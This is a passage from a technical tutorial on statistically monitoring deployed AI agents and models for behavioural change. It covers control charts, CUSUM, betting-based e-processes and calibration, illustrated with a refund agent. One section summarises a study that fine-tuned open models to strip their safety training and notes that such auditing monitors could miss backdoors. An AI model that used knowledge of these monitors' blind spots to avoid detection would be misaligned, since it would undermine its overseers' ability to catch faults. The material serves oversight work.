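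The analyst first calculates the ratio of observed to expected events for each negative control and takes its logarithm. With no bias, these values would scatter around zero by about as much as chance allows. If they centre on some other value, or scatter more widely, the analyst attributes the difference to systematic error and describes it by a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For the outcome of real interest, let $\hat\beta$ be the logarithm of the ratio and $s$ its standard error from chance alone. The usual test asks how far $\hat\beta/s$ lies from zero. The calibrated test uses

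$$z = \frac{\hat\beta - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2}}.$$

Suppose the refund agent's rate has been 2.4% for a week against a baseline of 2.0%. The ratio is 1.2, so $\hat\beta$ is 0.182, and with 840 wrongful denials $s$ is about 0.034. By the usual test, the rise is 5.3 standard errors, which would be strong evidence if the baseline were exact. But suppose negative controls give $\mu = 0.05$ and $\sigma = 0.10$, meaning that comparisons with last year are typically about 5% too high and often off by a further 10%. The calibrated $z$ is then only 1.25, which is weak evidence.

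More data would hardly help. As the number of decisions grows, $s$ shrinks towards zero but $\sigma$ does not, so $z$ can never exceed 1.32 for this rise. With these figures, no amount of data could make a rise of less than about 24% significant at the 5% level. This matters particularly for heavily used AI systems, where chance variation is so small that even a slight bias in the baseline looks like overwhelming evidence of a change.

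On real H1N1 data, the historical comparison flagged 28.0% of negative controls when the researchers looked at the data each month. Correcting for the repeated looks alone reduced this to 18.3%, calibration alone reduced it to 10.8%, and the two together reduced it to 5.4%, close to the intended 5%. The bias in the baseline was a bigger problem than the repeated looks, even though the comparison already adjusted for age, sex and visits to a doctor.

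Calibration makes an alarm more believable, but it reduces sensitivity and doesn't make a poor baseline more informative. Li and colleagues found that, in every scenario, calibration increased the share of simulated harms that went undetected. In the 2022 comparison of methods, the researchers had planned to report how many months each method needed to detect 80% of the simulated harms after calibration, but they lowered the target to 50% because almost no method reached 80% during the study. Historical comparison was still the fastest at detecting fourfold increases, but only the less biased methods could detect small ones.

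It also assumes that the outcome of interest has a bias like those of the negative controls. Schuemie and colleagues call this "a leap of faith", though a smaller one than assuming no bias at all. That seems right when there are many controls and they resemble the outcome. The researchers typically use 50 to 100.

Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, describe a stricter approach that can work with a single control. The control must be unaffected by the thing under study but share the sources of bias. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* describes a study of influenza vaccination that used hospital admissions for injury as the control, because a flu vaccine should not prevent accidents. If vaccinated people have fewer accidents, they were probably already healthier or more careful.

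For an AI system, a negative control would be an outcome that the system cannot influence but that responds to the same changes in customers, seasons and record-keeping. The retailer could count complaints about late parcels, provided that the refund agent has no part in deliveries. If a new complaint button doubles complaints about both refunds and parcels, the button is a more likely cause than the agent. Complaints about rude telephone staff would be a bad choice, because customers whom the agent wrongly refused may call angry and argue with staff. A retailer could probably find a handful of good controls, enough to expose a large bias, but finding the dozens needed for calibration would be much harder.

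### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

The comparisons so far assume that the system's output does not change the outcome used to judge it. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues consider a model that predicts whether a patient leaving hospital will be readmitted unexpectedly within 30 days (*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, 2024). A clinician who sees a high predicted risk may book a follow-up appointment. If the appointment prevents the readmission, the prediction will look like a mistake in the records.

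Suppose the model marks 200 of every 1,000 patients as high-risk. It correctly predicts that, without a follow-up, 40% of them and 5% of the other 800 would be readmitted. A follow-up halves the risk of readmission, and clinicians book one only for high-risk patients. At first they book one for 150 of the 200. Later they trust the model more and book one for 190.

| Readmission rate among | 150 of 200 followed up | 190 of 200 followed up |
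|---|---|---|
| All high-risk patients | 25% | 21% |
| All patients without a follow-up | 7.1% | 5.4% |
| High-risk patients without a follow-up | 40% | 40% |

The first two rates fall because clinicians behave differently, even though the model and the patients haven't changed. Leaving out the treated patients is not enough, because the remaining patients are increasingly low-risk. The rate stays constant only if the analyst compares untreated patients who had the same predicted risk.

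Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) recommend this last kind of comparison in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*. ("Performativity" is the term for this feedback.) They prove that an analyst can then ignore the feedback under either of two conditions. One is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the clinician's choice is unrelated to how the patient would fare untreated. If clinicians also consider age, for example, the analyst can compare patients with the same age and predicted risk.

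The other condition allows clinicians to use information that nobody records, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose they follow up the frailest high-risk patients, so that 30% of the untreated ones are readmitted instead of 40%. The 30% is too low, but if it later rises to 35%, the true rate has also risen by five points. The condition fails if clinicians change how they pick patients, which could easily happen as they get used to the model.

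The remedy also leaves less evidence. In the table, the number of untreated high-risk patients falls from 50 to 10 per 1,000, so a fault that mainly affects these patients will take much longer to detect. Simulations by Feng and colleagues showed the same pattern, although trust mattered little when the fault also affected low-risk patients, most of whom remained untreated.

An alternative keeps the overall rate but gives extra weight to untreated patients whom clinicians would usually treat. If only one high-risk patient in twenty goes untreated, that patient counts as twenty. In the simulations, a CUSUM built this way never detected the fault when trust was high, because the result depended too heavily on a few patients. It failed even with the true treatment probabilities, which a hospital would have to estimate.

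Random assignment would supply the missing evidence. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes holdout sets, in which some patients receive standard care whatever the model predicts. In the readmission study, follow-ups were the less common choice, so randomising them meant more patients received one and fewer were discharged as usual. This sped up detection if the fault affected patients who received a follow-up, but slowed it if the fault affected those discharged as usual. Among the methods that corrected for feedback, the fastest checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme for any group of patients, and it did about as well without randomisation. A naive chart of the uncorrected rates was sometimes the fastest method and sometimes among the slowest.

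A hospital may not know whether its predictions affect outcomes. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose assigning predictions at random before deploying a model and comparing the results. By their formula, telling a readmission rate of 40% from one of 20% takes about 40 patients in each group, while telling 22% from 20% takes about 3,200. With groups of these sizes, the test would detect the difference only about half the time, so a reliable test would need more patients. They acknowledge that such experiments can be too costly or unethical.

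The problem is worse when agents act on their own predictions. If an agent blocks a payment as fraudulent, nobody finds out whether it was. Letting a small random share of suspicious payments through would show how often such payments are fraudulent, but it would also allow some fraud.

### A baseline that already contains the fault

All these methods for detecting change need a period in which the system worked properly. Feng, Gossmann and their co-authors tested theirs on a model that predicts nausea after surgery, and assumed it had worked properly for the first 200 patients. Their method raised an alarm in late 2020, after the hospital had changed its use of anti-nausea drugs and the pandemic had changed who was having surgery. The alarm showed that later patients differed from the first 200, but could not confirm that the model had been right about those 200.

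Li and colleagues describe a case in which a contaminated baseline may have hidden a real signal. In the 2014–15 influenza season, a comparison of vaccinated people with themselves at other times showed an excess of seizures, but a comparison with historical rates did not. The historical rate may have already included seizures caused by the previous season's vaccine, or it may have been a poor estimate for that winter.

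Partial contamination also delays detection. Suppose the retailer estimates its baseline from 30 days of data, and the agent's rate rose from 2.0% to 2.4% for the last ten of them. The baseline will be 2.13%, so the rise will appear to be 0.27 points instead of 0.4. Because the time needed to detect a rise grows with the inverse square of its size, the retailer will need more than twice as long to detect this one. A later fault can contaminate a moving reference window in the same way.

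The agent in Section 1 wrongly denied 2.4% of claims from its first day, so its own history contains no change to detect. Calibration with negative controls won't help, because the agent doesn't affect them and they reveal only bias in the comparison. A case-mix prediction fitted to the agent's own decisions will include its mistakes in the expected rate. An earlier version of the agent is a safe comparison only if it lacks the fault, which is doubtful if both versions had similar training.

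The retailer needs a standard that does not come from the agent. The readmission study's check for overconfident predictions uses one, because it compares predicted risks with what happened to patients, regardless of how the model behaved before. An alarm may therefore mean that the model was wrong from the start rather than that it has got worse. For the refund agent, the random 5% of claims that go to staff would provide that standard. If staff wrongly deny 2.0%, the difference should become clear in six or seven weeks. But if staff make the same mistakes as the agent, perhaps because both follow the same faulty policy document, the two rates will agree, and only a check against what customers were actually entitled to will reveal the problem.

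## How control charts and sequential tests detect a change

Once the retailer has a baseline it trusts, it needs a rule for deciding each day whether to raise an alarm. The three classical rules differ in how they use data from earlier days. The Shewhart chart uses only the current day's data. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) includes earlier days but gives them less weight the older they are. The CUSUM adds up the evidence from successive days for as long as the total indicates a rise.

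All three can work with the same standardised figure. Let $p_t$ be the share of wrongful denials on day $t$, $p_0$ the baseline of 2.0%, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the daily rate, which is 0.198 percentage points. Then

$$z_t = \frac{p_t - p_0}{\sigma}$$

is the number of standard deviations by which day $t$ differs from the baseline. A day with 120 wrongful denials, or 2.4%, has a $z_t$ of about 2. For an unchanged agent, $z_t$ averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. The calculations below assume independent decisions and an exact baseline, so they are best cases.

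### Three rules on the same eight days

The Shewhart chart raises an alarm when $z_t$ exceeds 3, which here means 130 or more wrongful denials in a day. The retailer uses only the upper limit because it is worried about increases.

The EWMA is a running average,

$$m_t = \lambda z_t + (1-\lambda)\, m_{t-1}, \qquad m_0 = 0,$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the latest day. With $\lambda = 0.4$, today has a weight of 40%, yesterday 24% and the day before 14.4%. The alarm goes off when $m_t$ exceeds

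$$L\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}\left[1-(1-\lambda)^{2t}\right]}.$$

The square root is the standard deviation of $m_t$, and $L$ is the number of standard deviations allowed. With $L = 2.96$, the limit settles at 1.48 within a few days. According to course notes from Montana State University, an EWMA with $\lambda = 1$ is a Shewhart chart, and one with $\lambda$ near 0 performs much like a CUSUM.

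The CUSUM is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k), \qquad S_0 = 0,$$

with an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds $h$. The rule subtracts the allowance $k$ every day, so that the sum tends to fall when nothing has changed. With $k = 0.25$, it tends to climb only if the true rate is more than about 0.05 points above the baseline. The sum cannot go below zero, which stops a long run of good days from building up credit that would hide a later fault.

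In the invented data below, the agent's true rate rises from 2.0% to 2.4% at the start of day 4. The CUSUM uses $k = 0.25$ and $h = 8$.

| Day | Wrongful denials | $z_t$ | EWMA $m_t$ | CUSUM $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | −0.40 | −0.16 | 0 |
| 2 | 109 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 93 | −0.71 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 4 | 118 | 1.82 | 0.65 | 1.57 |
| 5 | 125 | 2.53 | 1.40 | 3.84 |
| 6 | 112 | 1.21 | 1.33 | 4.81 |
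| 7 | 127 | 2.73 | 1.89 | 7.28 |
| 8 | 121 | 2.12 | 1.98 | 9.15 |

The Shewhart chart raises no alarm, because no single day reaches 130. The EWMA passes its limit on day 7. The CUSUM passes 8 on day 8, when it rises to 7.28 + 2.12 − 0.25 = 9.15.

A CUSUM alarm also roughly indicates when the change happened and how large it was. The sum was last at zero on day 3, which suggests that the fault began on day 4. The lecture notes *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013) estimate the size of the shift as $k$ plus the final sum divided by the number of days since the sum left zero. Here that is 0.25 + 9.15/5, or 2.08 standard deviations, which puts the new rate at about 2.41%. If the retailer had updated the agent on the evening of day 3, it would have reason to check that update first.

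### How long each rule takes

To compare rules fairly, we need the *average run length*, the average time until a rule raises an alarm. It should be long when the process hasn't changed and short when it has, and its value after a change depends on what the change is.

The Shewhart chart tests each day's count separately. If the agent hasn't changed, the count has a 0.135% chance of being more than three standard deviations above the mean on a given day, so false alarms come on average every 1/0.00135 ≈ 741 days. With a lower limit as well, the average would be 370 days. Both figures are based on a normal distribution. Real counts have a slightly longer upper tail, and an exact calculation for a limit of 130 denials gives a false alarm about every 480 days.

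Suppose the rate rises to 2.1%, which adds five wrongful denials a day. This increase is half a standard deviation, so the count must rise another 2.5 standard deviations by chance to trigger an alarm. That has a 0.62% probability each day, which makes the average wait about 160 days. Counts also vary slightly more at the higher rate, which shortens the wait to about 135 days.

The CUSUM is harder because each day's sum depends on the previous one. Maghsoodloo and Chen, Yang and Yao (2018), in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, both use an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund:

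$$\text{average run length} \approx \frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad b = h + 1.166.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the shift, measured in standard deviations, minus $k$, and the 1.166 corrects for the sum usually overshooting $h$. When $\Delta$ is zero, the result is $b^2$.

With $k = 0.25$ and $h = 8$, $b$ is 9.166. If nothing has changed, $\Delta = -0.25$ and the formula gives

$$\frac{e^{4.583} - 4.583 - 1}{0.125} \approx 738 \text{ days},$$

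so false alarms are about as rare as on the Shewhart chart. For a rise to 2.1%, $\Delta = 0.25$ and

$$\frac{e^{-4.583} + 4.583 - 1}{0.125} \approx 29 \text{ days}.$$

The agent would wrongly refuse some 145 extra customers before the CUSUM alarm, compared with 675 to 800 before the Shewhart alarm.

Siegmund's approximation is good enough for this purpose. For a CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 3$, it gives run lengths of 118.6 with no shift and 17.36 for a shift of half a standard deviation. R Documentation's *xcusum.arl*, the help page for a program that computes run lengths numerically, lists published values of 117.4 and 17.35.

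The next table compares four rules, each of which gives a false alarm about once every 740 days. The EWMA figures come from a textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, whose charts have upper and lower limits. Dropping the lower limit roughly doubles the time between false alarms and barely changes the detection delays. The lower end of each range for the Shewhart chart allows for the greater variation at the higher rate.

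| True rate | Shewhart | EWMA, $\lambda = 0.4$ | CUSUM, $k = 0.25$, $h = 8$ | CUSUM, $k = 1$, $h = 2.49$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% (no change) | 741 days | about 740 | 738 | 745 |
| 2.1% | 135–160 | 58 | 29 | 68 |
| 2.2% | 35–44 | 13 | 11 | 13 |
| 2.4% | 5–6 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

For a rise to 2.4%, the Shewhart chart and the first CUSUM both take about five days, so the retailer gains little from using the more elaborate CUSUM. It helps more with small rises, which can do more damage in total because they go undetected for longer. Even with the first CUSUM, about 145 customers lose a refund before the alarm if the rate rises to 2.1%, compared with about 100 if it rises to 2.4%.

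The Shewhart chart detects very large jumps fastest. If the rate jumps to 3%, it will usually raise an alarm on the first day, whereas the first CUSUM will need two days. According to the textbook chapter, people often run both charts together for this reason. This produces more false alarms, since either chart can raise one.

The chapter also describes a 1982 proposal by Lucas and Crosier to restart the sum at $h/2$ instead of zero after a repair, in case the repair has failed. On a two-sided chart with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, this cut the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.35. The average time to a false alarm fell only from 465 observations to 430. The retailer could do the same after each update of its agent, when a new fault is most likely.

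An operator may also want to combine several measures, such as wrongful denials, complaints and staff overrides, in a single chart. This slows detection if nobody knows which of them will change. Chen and colleagues recomputed how long a standard multivariate CUSUM takes to detect a shift when it is set to give a false alarm every 200 periods. For a shift of the same overall size, it took about 10 periods with two measures and 27 with twenty. Their own chart was faster, but it assumes that the measures will tend to shift in a particular combination.

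### In what sense the CUSUM is optimal

The CUSUM has a strong theoretical justification. Consider all rules whose average time to a false alarm is at least some chosen figure, such as 740 days. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging them by their worst-case delay,

$$\sup_{\nu}\; \operatorname{ess\,sup}\; \mathbb{E}_\nu\!\left[(T - \nu + 1)^+ \mid z_1, \dots, z_{\nu-1}\right],$$

where $\nu$ is the first day after the change and $T$ is the day of the alarm. The expression takes the average delay for the least convenient day of change and the least helpful record before it. For a CUSUM, the least helpful record is one that has left the sum at zero, which is also the starting point for the run lengths in the table.

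Lorden proved that the CUSUM minimises this delay in the limit as false alarms become rarer. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that it minimises the delay exactly for any chosen false-alarm rate.

The theorem requires independent observations, a sudden and permanent change, and known distributions before and after it. The optimal CUSUM adds up the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable each observation is under the distribution after the change than under the one before. For normally distributed figures and a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations, this logarithm is $\delta(z_t - \delta/2)$, so $k$ is usually set to half the shift that the operator most wants to detect.

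The retailer doesn't know how large a future fault will be, so it can't be sure of using the optimal chart. In the table, the CUSUM with $k = 0.25$ suits a rise to 2.1% and the one with $k = 1$ suits a rise to 2.4%. The first takes five days instead of three to detect the larger rise, and the second takes 68 days instead of 29 to detect the smaller one. Tuning the chart for too large a shift therefore adds more delay here than tuning it for too small a shift.

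Outcomes may also not be independent when an AI agent's customers learn from its earlier answers. For language models, Xie suggests looking for a change in how each score depends on the preceding interactions, which requires a more complicated model than a fixed average. A fault that grows slowly violates another of the theorem's assumptions.

Even under ideal conditions, which method is optimal depends on how detection delay is measured. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure does better than the CUSUM when the delay is averaged over all possible times of change rather than measured in the worst case. It adds up the evidence for a change on each possible day, whereas the CUSUM uses only the day with the strongest evidence.

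### Why repeated looks inflate false alarms

Unlike ordinary significance tests, control charts are designed to account for daily checking. Suppose the retailer updates its agent and wants to know whether the rate of wrongful denials has changed. An ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the retailer chooses the date in advance and tests once. If the retailer instead tests all the data so far at the end of each day and stops at the first significant result, that chance rises to about 14% after five days, 19% after ten and 37% after a hundred.

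The increase comes from choosing when to stop. The cumulative excess rises and falls by chance, and each new test is another chance to find it at an extreme. If the retailer kept testing indefinitely, it would eventually find a significant result even if the update had changed nothing. The same problem contributed to the false alarms in vaccine monitoring in Section 3. Vaccine researchers often correct for it with a sequential test called MaxSPRT, but there is also a more general solution.

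### Testing by betting

Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the agent's error rate is 2.4%, not 2.0%. Each wrongful denial multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.024/0.020 = 1.2. Every other decision multiplies it by 0.976/0.980, or about 0.996. If the true rate is 2.0%, the average multiplier is

$$0.02 \times \frac{0.024}{0.020} + 0.98 \times \frac{0.976}{0.980} = 1,$$

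so the game is fair and the gambler cannot expect to profit.

Wealth of this kind is an example of an *e-process*: a quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative, and has an average of at most 1 whenever one decides to stop, provided that the hypothesis under test is true. The French mathematician Jean Ville showed in 1939 how rarely such wealth can grow large. If $W_t$ is the wealth at time $t$, then

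$$P\left(\sup_t W_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 5\%$, the alarm goes off when the gambler's wealth reaches 20 units. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. If it were higher, a gambler who stopped there would finish with more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit on average, but a fair game can't raise average wealth above the 1 unit the gambler started with. The 5% limit covers the whole future, so the retailer can check after every decision, and stop or continue as it likes, without raising the chance of a false alarm above 5%.

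If the true rate is 2.4% from the start, a typical day has 120 wrongful denials and multiplies the gambler's wealth by about 6.8. Two such days bring it to about 46, well past the alarm threshold of 20. A typical day at 2.0% divides it by about six. If the fault appears only after 30 days at 2.0%, the gambler will need about another 30 days to recover the losses and reach the threshold.

The CUSUM avoids this delay because its sum cannot fall below zero. With the optimal choice of $k$, the sum is the logarithm of the gambler's wealth, up to a scale factor, so the gambler is topped up to one unit whenever the wealth would fall below that. However, a gambler who keeps receiving new money will eventually reach any target by luck, so Ville's inequality no longer applies.

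### Two kinds of false-alarm control

An operator has to choose between a control chart, which guarantees a long average time between false alarms, and an e-process with a threshold of 1/α, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to α. A Shewhart chart that averages 741 days between false alarms still has a 39% chance of raising one in the first year and a 77% chance within three years.

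The second guarantee is stronger, but it makes late changes harder to detect. Dividing the initial unit among many gamblers who start betting on successive days can reduce the losses from ordinary days. The gambler who starts on day $j$ receives $6/(\pi^2 j^2)$ of the unit. These shares add up to 1, so Ville's inequality still holds. Using the ordinary approximation in my formulas, I estimate that a rise to 2.4% on day 365 then takes about eight days to detect, which many operators could accept. A rise to 2.1% takes about four months, compared with 29 days for the CUSUM.

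The choice depends on what happens after an alarm. A retailer that can check an alarm in an afternoon should prefer the faster chart and accept a false alarm every year or two. A regulator that would suspend a service because of an alarm has more reason to limit the chance of ever having a false one.

### Auditing a changed language model

In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Richter, He and colleagues use betting to test whether a model's behaviour has changed since its last safety evaluation. The auditor sends the same prompts to the original model and the current one, and a program scores each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. The auditor needs only the models' answers, not access to their internals.

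A small neural network places the bets. It learns from earlier batches to tell the two models' scores apart, and then bets on the next batch. If $b$ and $b'$ are the original and current models' scores on a prompt, and $\phi$ is the network's function, that prompt multiplies the wealth by

$$\frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}}.$$

The test raises an alarm when the network's accumulated betting wealth reaches 1/α. The network bets on each answer before training on it, so it can keep improving without invalidating the guarantee on false alarms.

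The tolerance $\epsilon$ is the amount of change the auditor is willing to ignore. The test measures change as the largest average difference between $\phi(b)$ and $\phi(b')$ that any permitted network could produce. If this is at most $\epsilon$, the average multiplier is at most $(1+\epsilon)/e^{\epsilon}$, which never exceeds 1. With $\epsilon = 0$, the auditor tests for any change.

For the strict test, the researchers fine-tuned versions of three open models, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, on unsafe answers to remove their safety training. They saved ten altered versions of each model and compared their toxicity with the original's. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. It detected more heavily altered versions sooner, often within hundreds of prompts. When the researchers compared each original model with itself, using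 different random seeds, the false positive rate stayed below the intended 5%.

They then tested the tolerance on versions of Llama 3 fine-tuned for ordinary tasks. The smallest tolerance, 0.0038, was the distance produced by changing only the random sampling settings. At this level the test flagged all five versions every time. One of them, trained on tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a version deliberately made less likely to refuse requests. At higher tolerances the detection rate fell, as intended. In two cases the test wrongly flagged a version in 3 of 24 runs, but if the true false-alarm rate were 5%, chance would produce at least 3 false alarms about 12% of the time.

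In another experiment, the researchers compared Llama 3's translations with those of Aya 23, a multilingual model. They set the tolerance to how much adding examples to Llama 3's prompts would change its translations. The test detected the change of model in nearly every run after 100 samples. The change was an improvement, so a human needs to interpret this kind of alarm.

The tolerance is harder to choose than the formula suggests, because the estimated distance between some models kept growing as the researchers used more data. A tolerance estimated from a small sample may therefore not suit a larger one. The researchers also acknowledge that the test could miss a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that only special prompts trigger) and that nobody has a reliable program for scoring deception.

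The figure of "hundreds of prompts" applies to large changes in behaviour. For the refund agent, even a betting test given both exact rates would need about 7,800 decisions, on average, to detect a rise from 2.0% to 2.4% at the 5% level. A test that also had to infer what had changed from the data would need more.

### Monitoring through repeated updates

Operators replace models, documents and settings many times, and each replacement may need a new statistical guarantee. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) shows that if each of 100 independent guarantees has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 99.4%.

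In one study, a question-answering service returns a set of possible answers, and a miss occurs when the set omits the correct one. Before deploying each new version, the operator tests it on fresh questions and uses the scores it gives the correct answers to set a cut-off for including an answer in the set. The operator also calculates an allowance, an upper bound on the miss rate, from the number of questions, the target miss rate and the accepted chance of error. The calculations for all versions, including those the operator never deploys, share one error budget. The test tracks the wealth of a hypothetical gambler who bets that the service misses more often than the allowance, and this wealth carries over from one version to the next. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays within the total budget, however many updates there are.

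The researchers replayed answers by the language model Qwen2.5 to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with a total budget of 5%. The monitor raised an alarm within 5,000 questions in all 210 replays with a harmful change, and in none of the 222 replays with a harmless change or no change. The monitor ignores changes that don't raise the miss rate above the allowance, which is an advantage over Richter and colleagues' test if the operator cares only about errors. It can also catch a system that was faulty from its first day, because the operator doesn't have to assume that the system's past behaviour was acceptable.

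In one of the paper's examples, a test of 100 questions with a target miss rate of 10% gives an allowance of 17.5%, so the service could miss that often without justifying an alarm. A larger test would narrow the gap between the target and the allowance. The method also needs the correct answer to every question it bets on, and the refund retailer would have that answer only after staff had re-examined the claim.

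### Monitors that learn what to look for

The rules so far require someone to choose the measure in advance or keep an earlier model for comparison. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that requires neither. It reads a single stream of text or images and continually updates its estimate of what has changed. Before each item arrives, it chooses a feature that it predicts will be more common after the change. It then bets on the difference in that feature between the new item and the average of a calibration set, a sample from before the change.

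This method uses the Shiryaev–Roberts idea to control the average time to a false alarm. A new gambler joins at every step with one unit, and all the gamblers place the same bets. If nothing has changed, their total wealth averages no more than the one unit per step they brought. A false alarm at a threshold of 1/α units therefore takes at least 1/α steps on average. In the refund case, with one step a day and a threshold of 740 units, typical days at 2.4% would bring the total to about 8, 62, 430 and then 2,950, so the alarm would come on the fourth day.

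The guarantee is exact only if the true pre-change average is known. If the average is estimated from a calibration set, the guarantee holds in the limit as the set grows, but in the researchers' experiments 30 items were enough to keep false alarms about as rare as intended.

In one experiment, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The fastest practical monitor used a language model to generate yes-or-no questions, which soon included whether a review mentioned the restaurant's atmosphere. It detected the change sooner than a fixed monitor that the researchers had set to track ambiance from the start, apparently because their description of the topic matched the reviews poorly.

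The researchers also tested the method on clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, from the 60 days before and after a known update. All the adaptive monitors detected the update much faster than the fixed ones. The questions the adaptive monitors learned showed that clinicians had to restructure drafts or delete irrelevant material less often after the update, and rheumatologists at the hospital agreed that the notes had improved. The hospital's AI team found these questions more useful than an unexplained alarm, but Zhou and colleagues warn that a question may describe something that only accompanies the real cause.

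A calibration set of 30 would be far too small for rare harms. At a rate of 2%, 30 refund decisions contain fewer than one wrongful denial on average. The standard error of the estimated rate is about 2.6 percentage points, more than six times the rise from 2.0% to 2.4%. The retailer could use an adaptive monitor to detect changes in the agent's letters or customers' replies, but it would still need a CUSUM and a much larger reference sample to detect a small increase in wrongful denials.

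## Choosing the alarm threshold

A lower threshold catches a faulty agent sooner but produces more false alarms. The first CUSUM in Section 4, with $k = 0.25$ and a threshold of 8, takes about 29 days to detect a rise to 2.1% and gives a false alarm about every 740 days. Raising the threshold to 12.5 makes false alarms ten times rarer, about one every 20 years, but lengthens the delay to about 47 days. At five extra wrongful denials a day, the longer delay means about 90 more customers are wrongly denied a refund.

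### Why the delay grows slowly

At 2.1%, the sum climbs by about 0.25 a day on average, so it takes 18 days to cover the extra 4.5 units. If the agent hasn't changed, the sum tends to fall and rises only during a run of bad luck. In that case, each extra unit of threshold multiplies the average time between false alarms by about 1.65. Because this time grows exponentially with the threshold while the detection delay grows only in proportion to it, making false alarms another ten times rarer would add only another 18 days to the delay.

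Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give the general result. As false alarms become rare, the shortest achievable delay grows like

$$\frac{\log \gamma}{I},$$

where $\gamma$ is the average time between false alarms and $I$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount of evidence that one day of data provides once the change has happened. For normally distributed figures and a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations, $I = \delta^2/2$. This is 0.125 for a rise to 2.1% and 2 for a rise to 2.4%. With a chart tuned to the rise in question, making false alarms ten times rarer adds 18 days in the first case and little more than one day in the second.

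### Using costs to set the threshold

Suppose a false alarm costs the retailer $3,000 in staff time, each wrongful denial does $100 of harm, and a fault that raises the rate to 2.1% begins about once in 1,000 days. Let $c_F$ be the cost of a false alarm, $c_D$ the cost of a day's delay ($500), and $\rho$ the chance that a fault begins on a given day. The average daily cost is roughly

$$\frac{c_F}{\gamma} + \rho\, c_D\left(a + \frac{\log\gamma}{I}\right),$$

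where $a$ is a constant. It is lowest when

$$\gamma = \frac{c_F\, I}{\rho\, c_D} = \frac{3000 \times 0.125}{0.001 \times 500} = 750 \text{ days},$$

so the threshold of 8 is about right. If every false alarm closed the refund service for a day and cost $30,000, the best interval would be ten times as long.

The retailer will know these costs only roughly, but some errors would raise the total cost more than others. With the original figures, a threshold that gives a false alarm every 7,400 days would make the total cost about 30% higher than its minimum, while one that gives a false alarm every 74 days would make it about two and a half times the minimum.

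In the 1960s A. N. Shiryaev used costs of this kind to derive an optimal rule for the case where the chance of a change, $\rho$, is the same each day until one occurs. The monitor should raise an alarm once the probability that a change has already happened passes a fixed level. Calculating that probability requires an estimate of $\rho$, which is hard to obtain for a new kind of agent.

As Section 4 showed, a chart with a long average interval between false alarms can still give one early. In *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020) therefore set the probability of a false alarm among one year's patients instead. They simulate 100,000 years of normal performance, record the highest point each CUSUM reaches, and choose a limit that only, say, 5% of those peaks exceed.

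This worked well except in some simulations of small hospitals, with seven patients a year. In one of these, the limit was zero, so every patient triggered an alarm. Most charts for small hospitals also missed real deteriorations within the year. No choice of threshold can make up for so little data, and this would also apply to an AI system that makes only a few relevant decisions a year.

### A thousand systems at once

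Suppose a regulator monitors 1,000 AI systems, of which 5 are misbehaving. Each review has an 80% chance of flagging a misbehaving system and a 2% chance of flagging a good one. The regulator should expect 5 × 0.8 = 4 true alarms and 995 × 0.02 ≈ 20 false ones per review, so about one alarm in six is correct. This share, the *positive predictive value*, depends on how common misbehaviour is. If 100 of the systems were misbehaving, the same test would give 80 true alarms and 18 false ones.

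Real rating schemes can flag many average performers by chance. HealthGrades, a US company that rates hospitals, gave one star to hospitals significantly worse than expected and five stars to those significantly better. It counted a result as significant if it fell outside a range that would contain 90% of average hospitals. Chance alone would put 5% of average hospitals in each group, and HealthGrades reported 10% to 15% in each. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, conclude that between a third and a half of the hospitals given one or five stars were probably false positives.

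The standard corrections limit different error rates. The Bonferroni correction limits the *familywise error rate*, the chance of even one false alarm, by dividing the permitted 5% among the 1,000 systems. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false, and relaxes its threshold when many systems have suspicious results. The table compares the two for a single review, assuming that test results are normally distributed and average 2.9 standard deviations higher for misbehaving systems. These assumptions give the 80% and 2% above.

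| Rule | Misbehaving systems caught, of 5 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No correction (2% for each system) | 4.0 | 20 |
| Fixed 0.1% for each system | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% false discovery rate | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Bonferroni, 5% familywise error rate | 0.8 | 0.05 |

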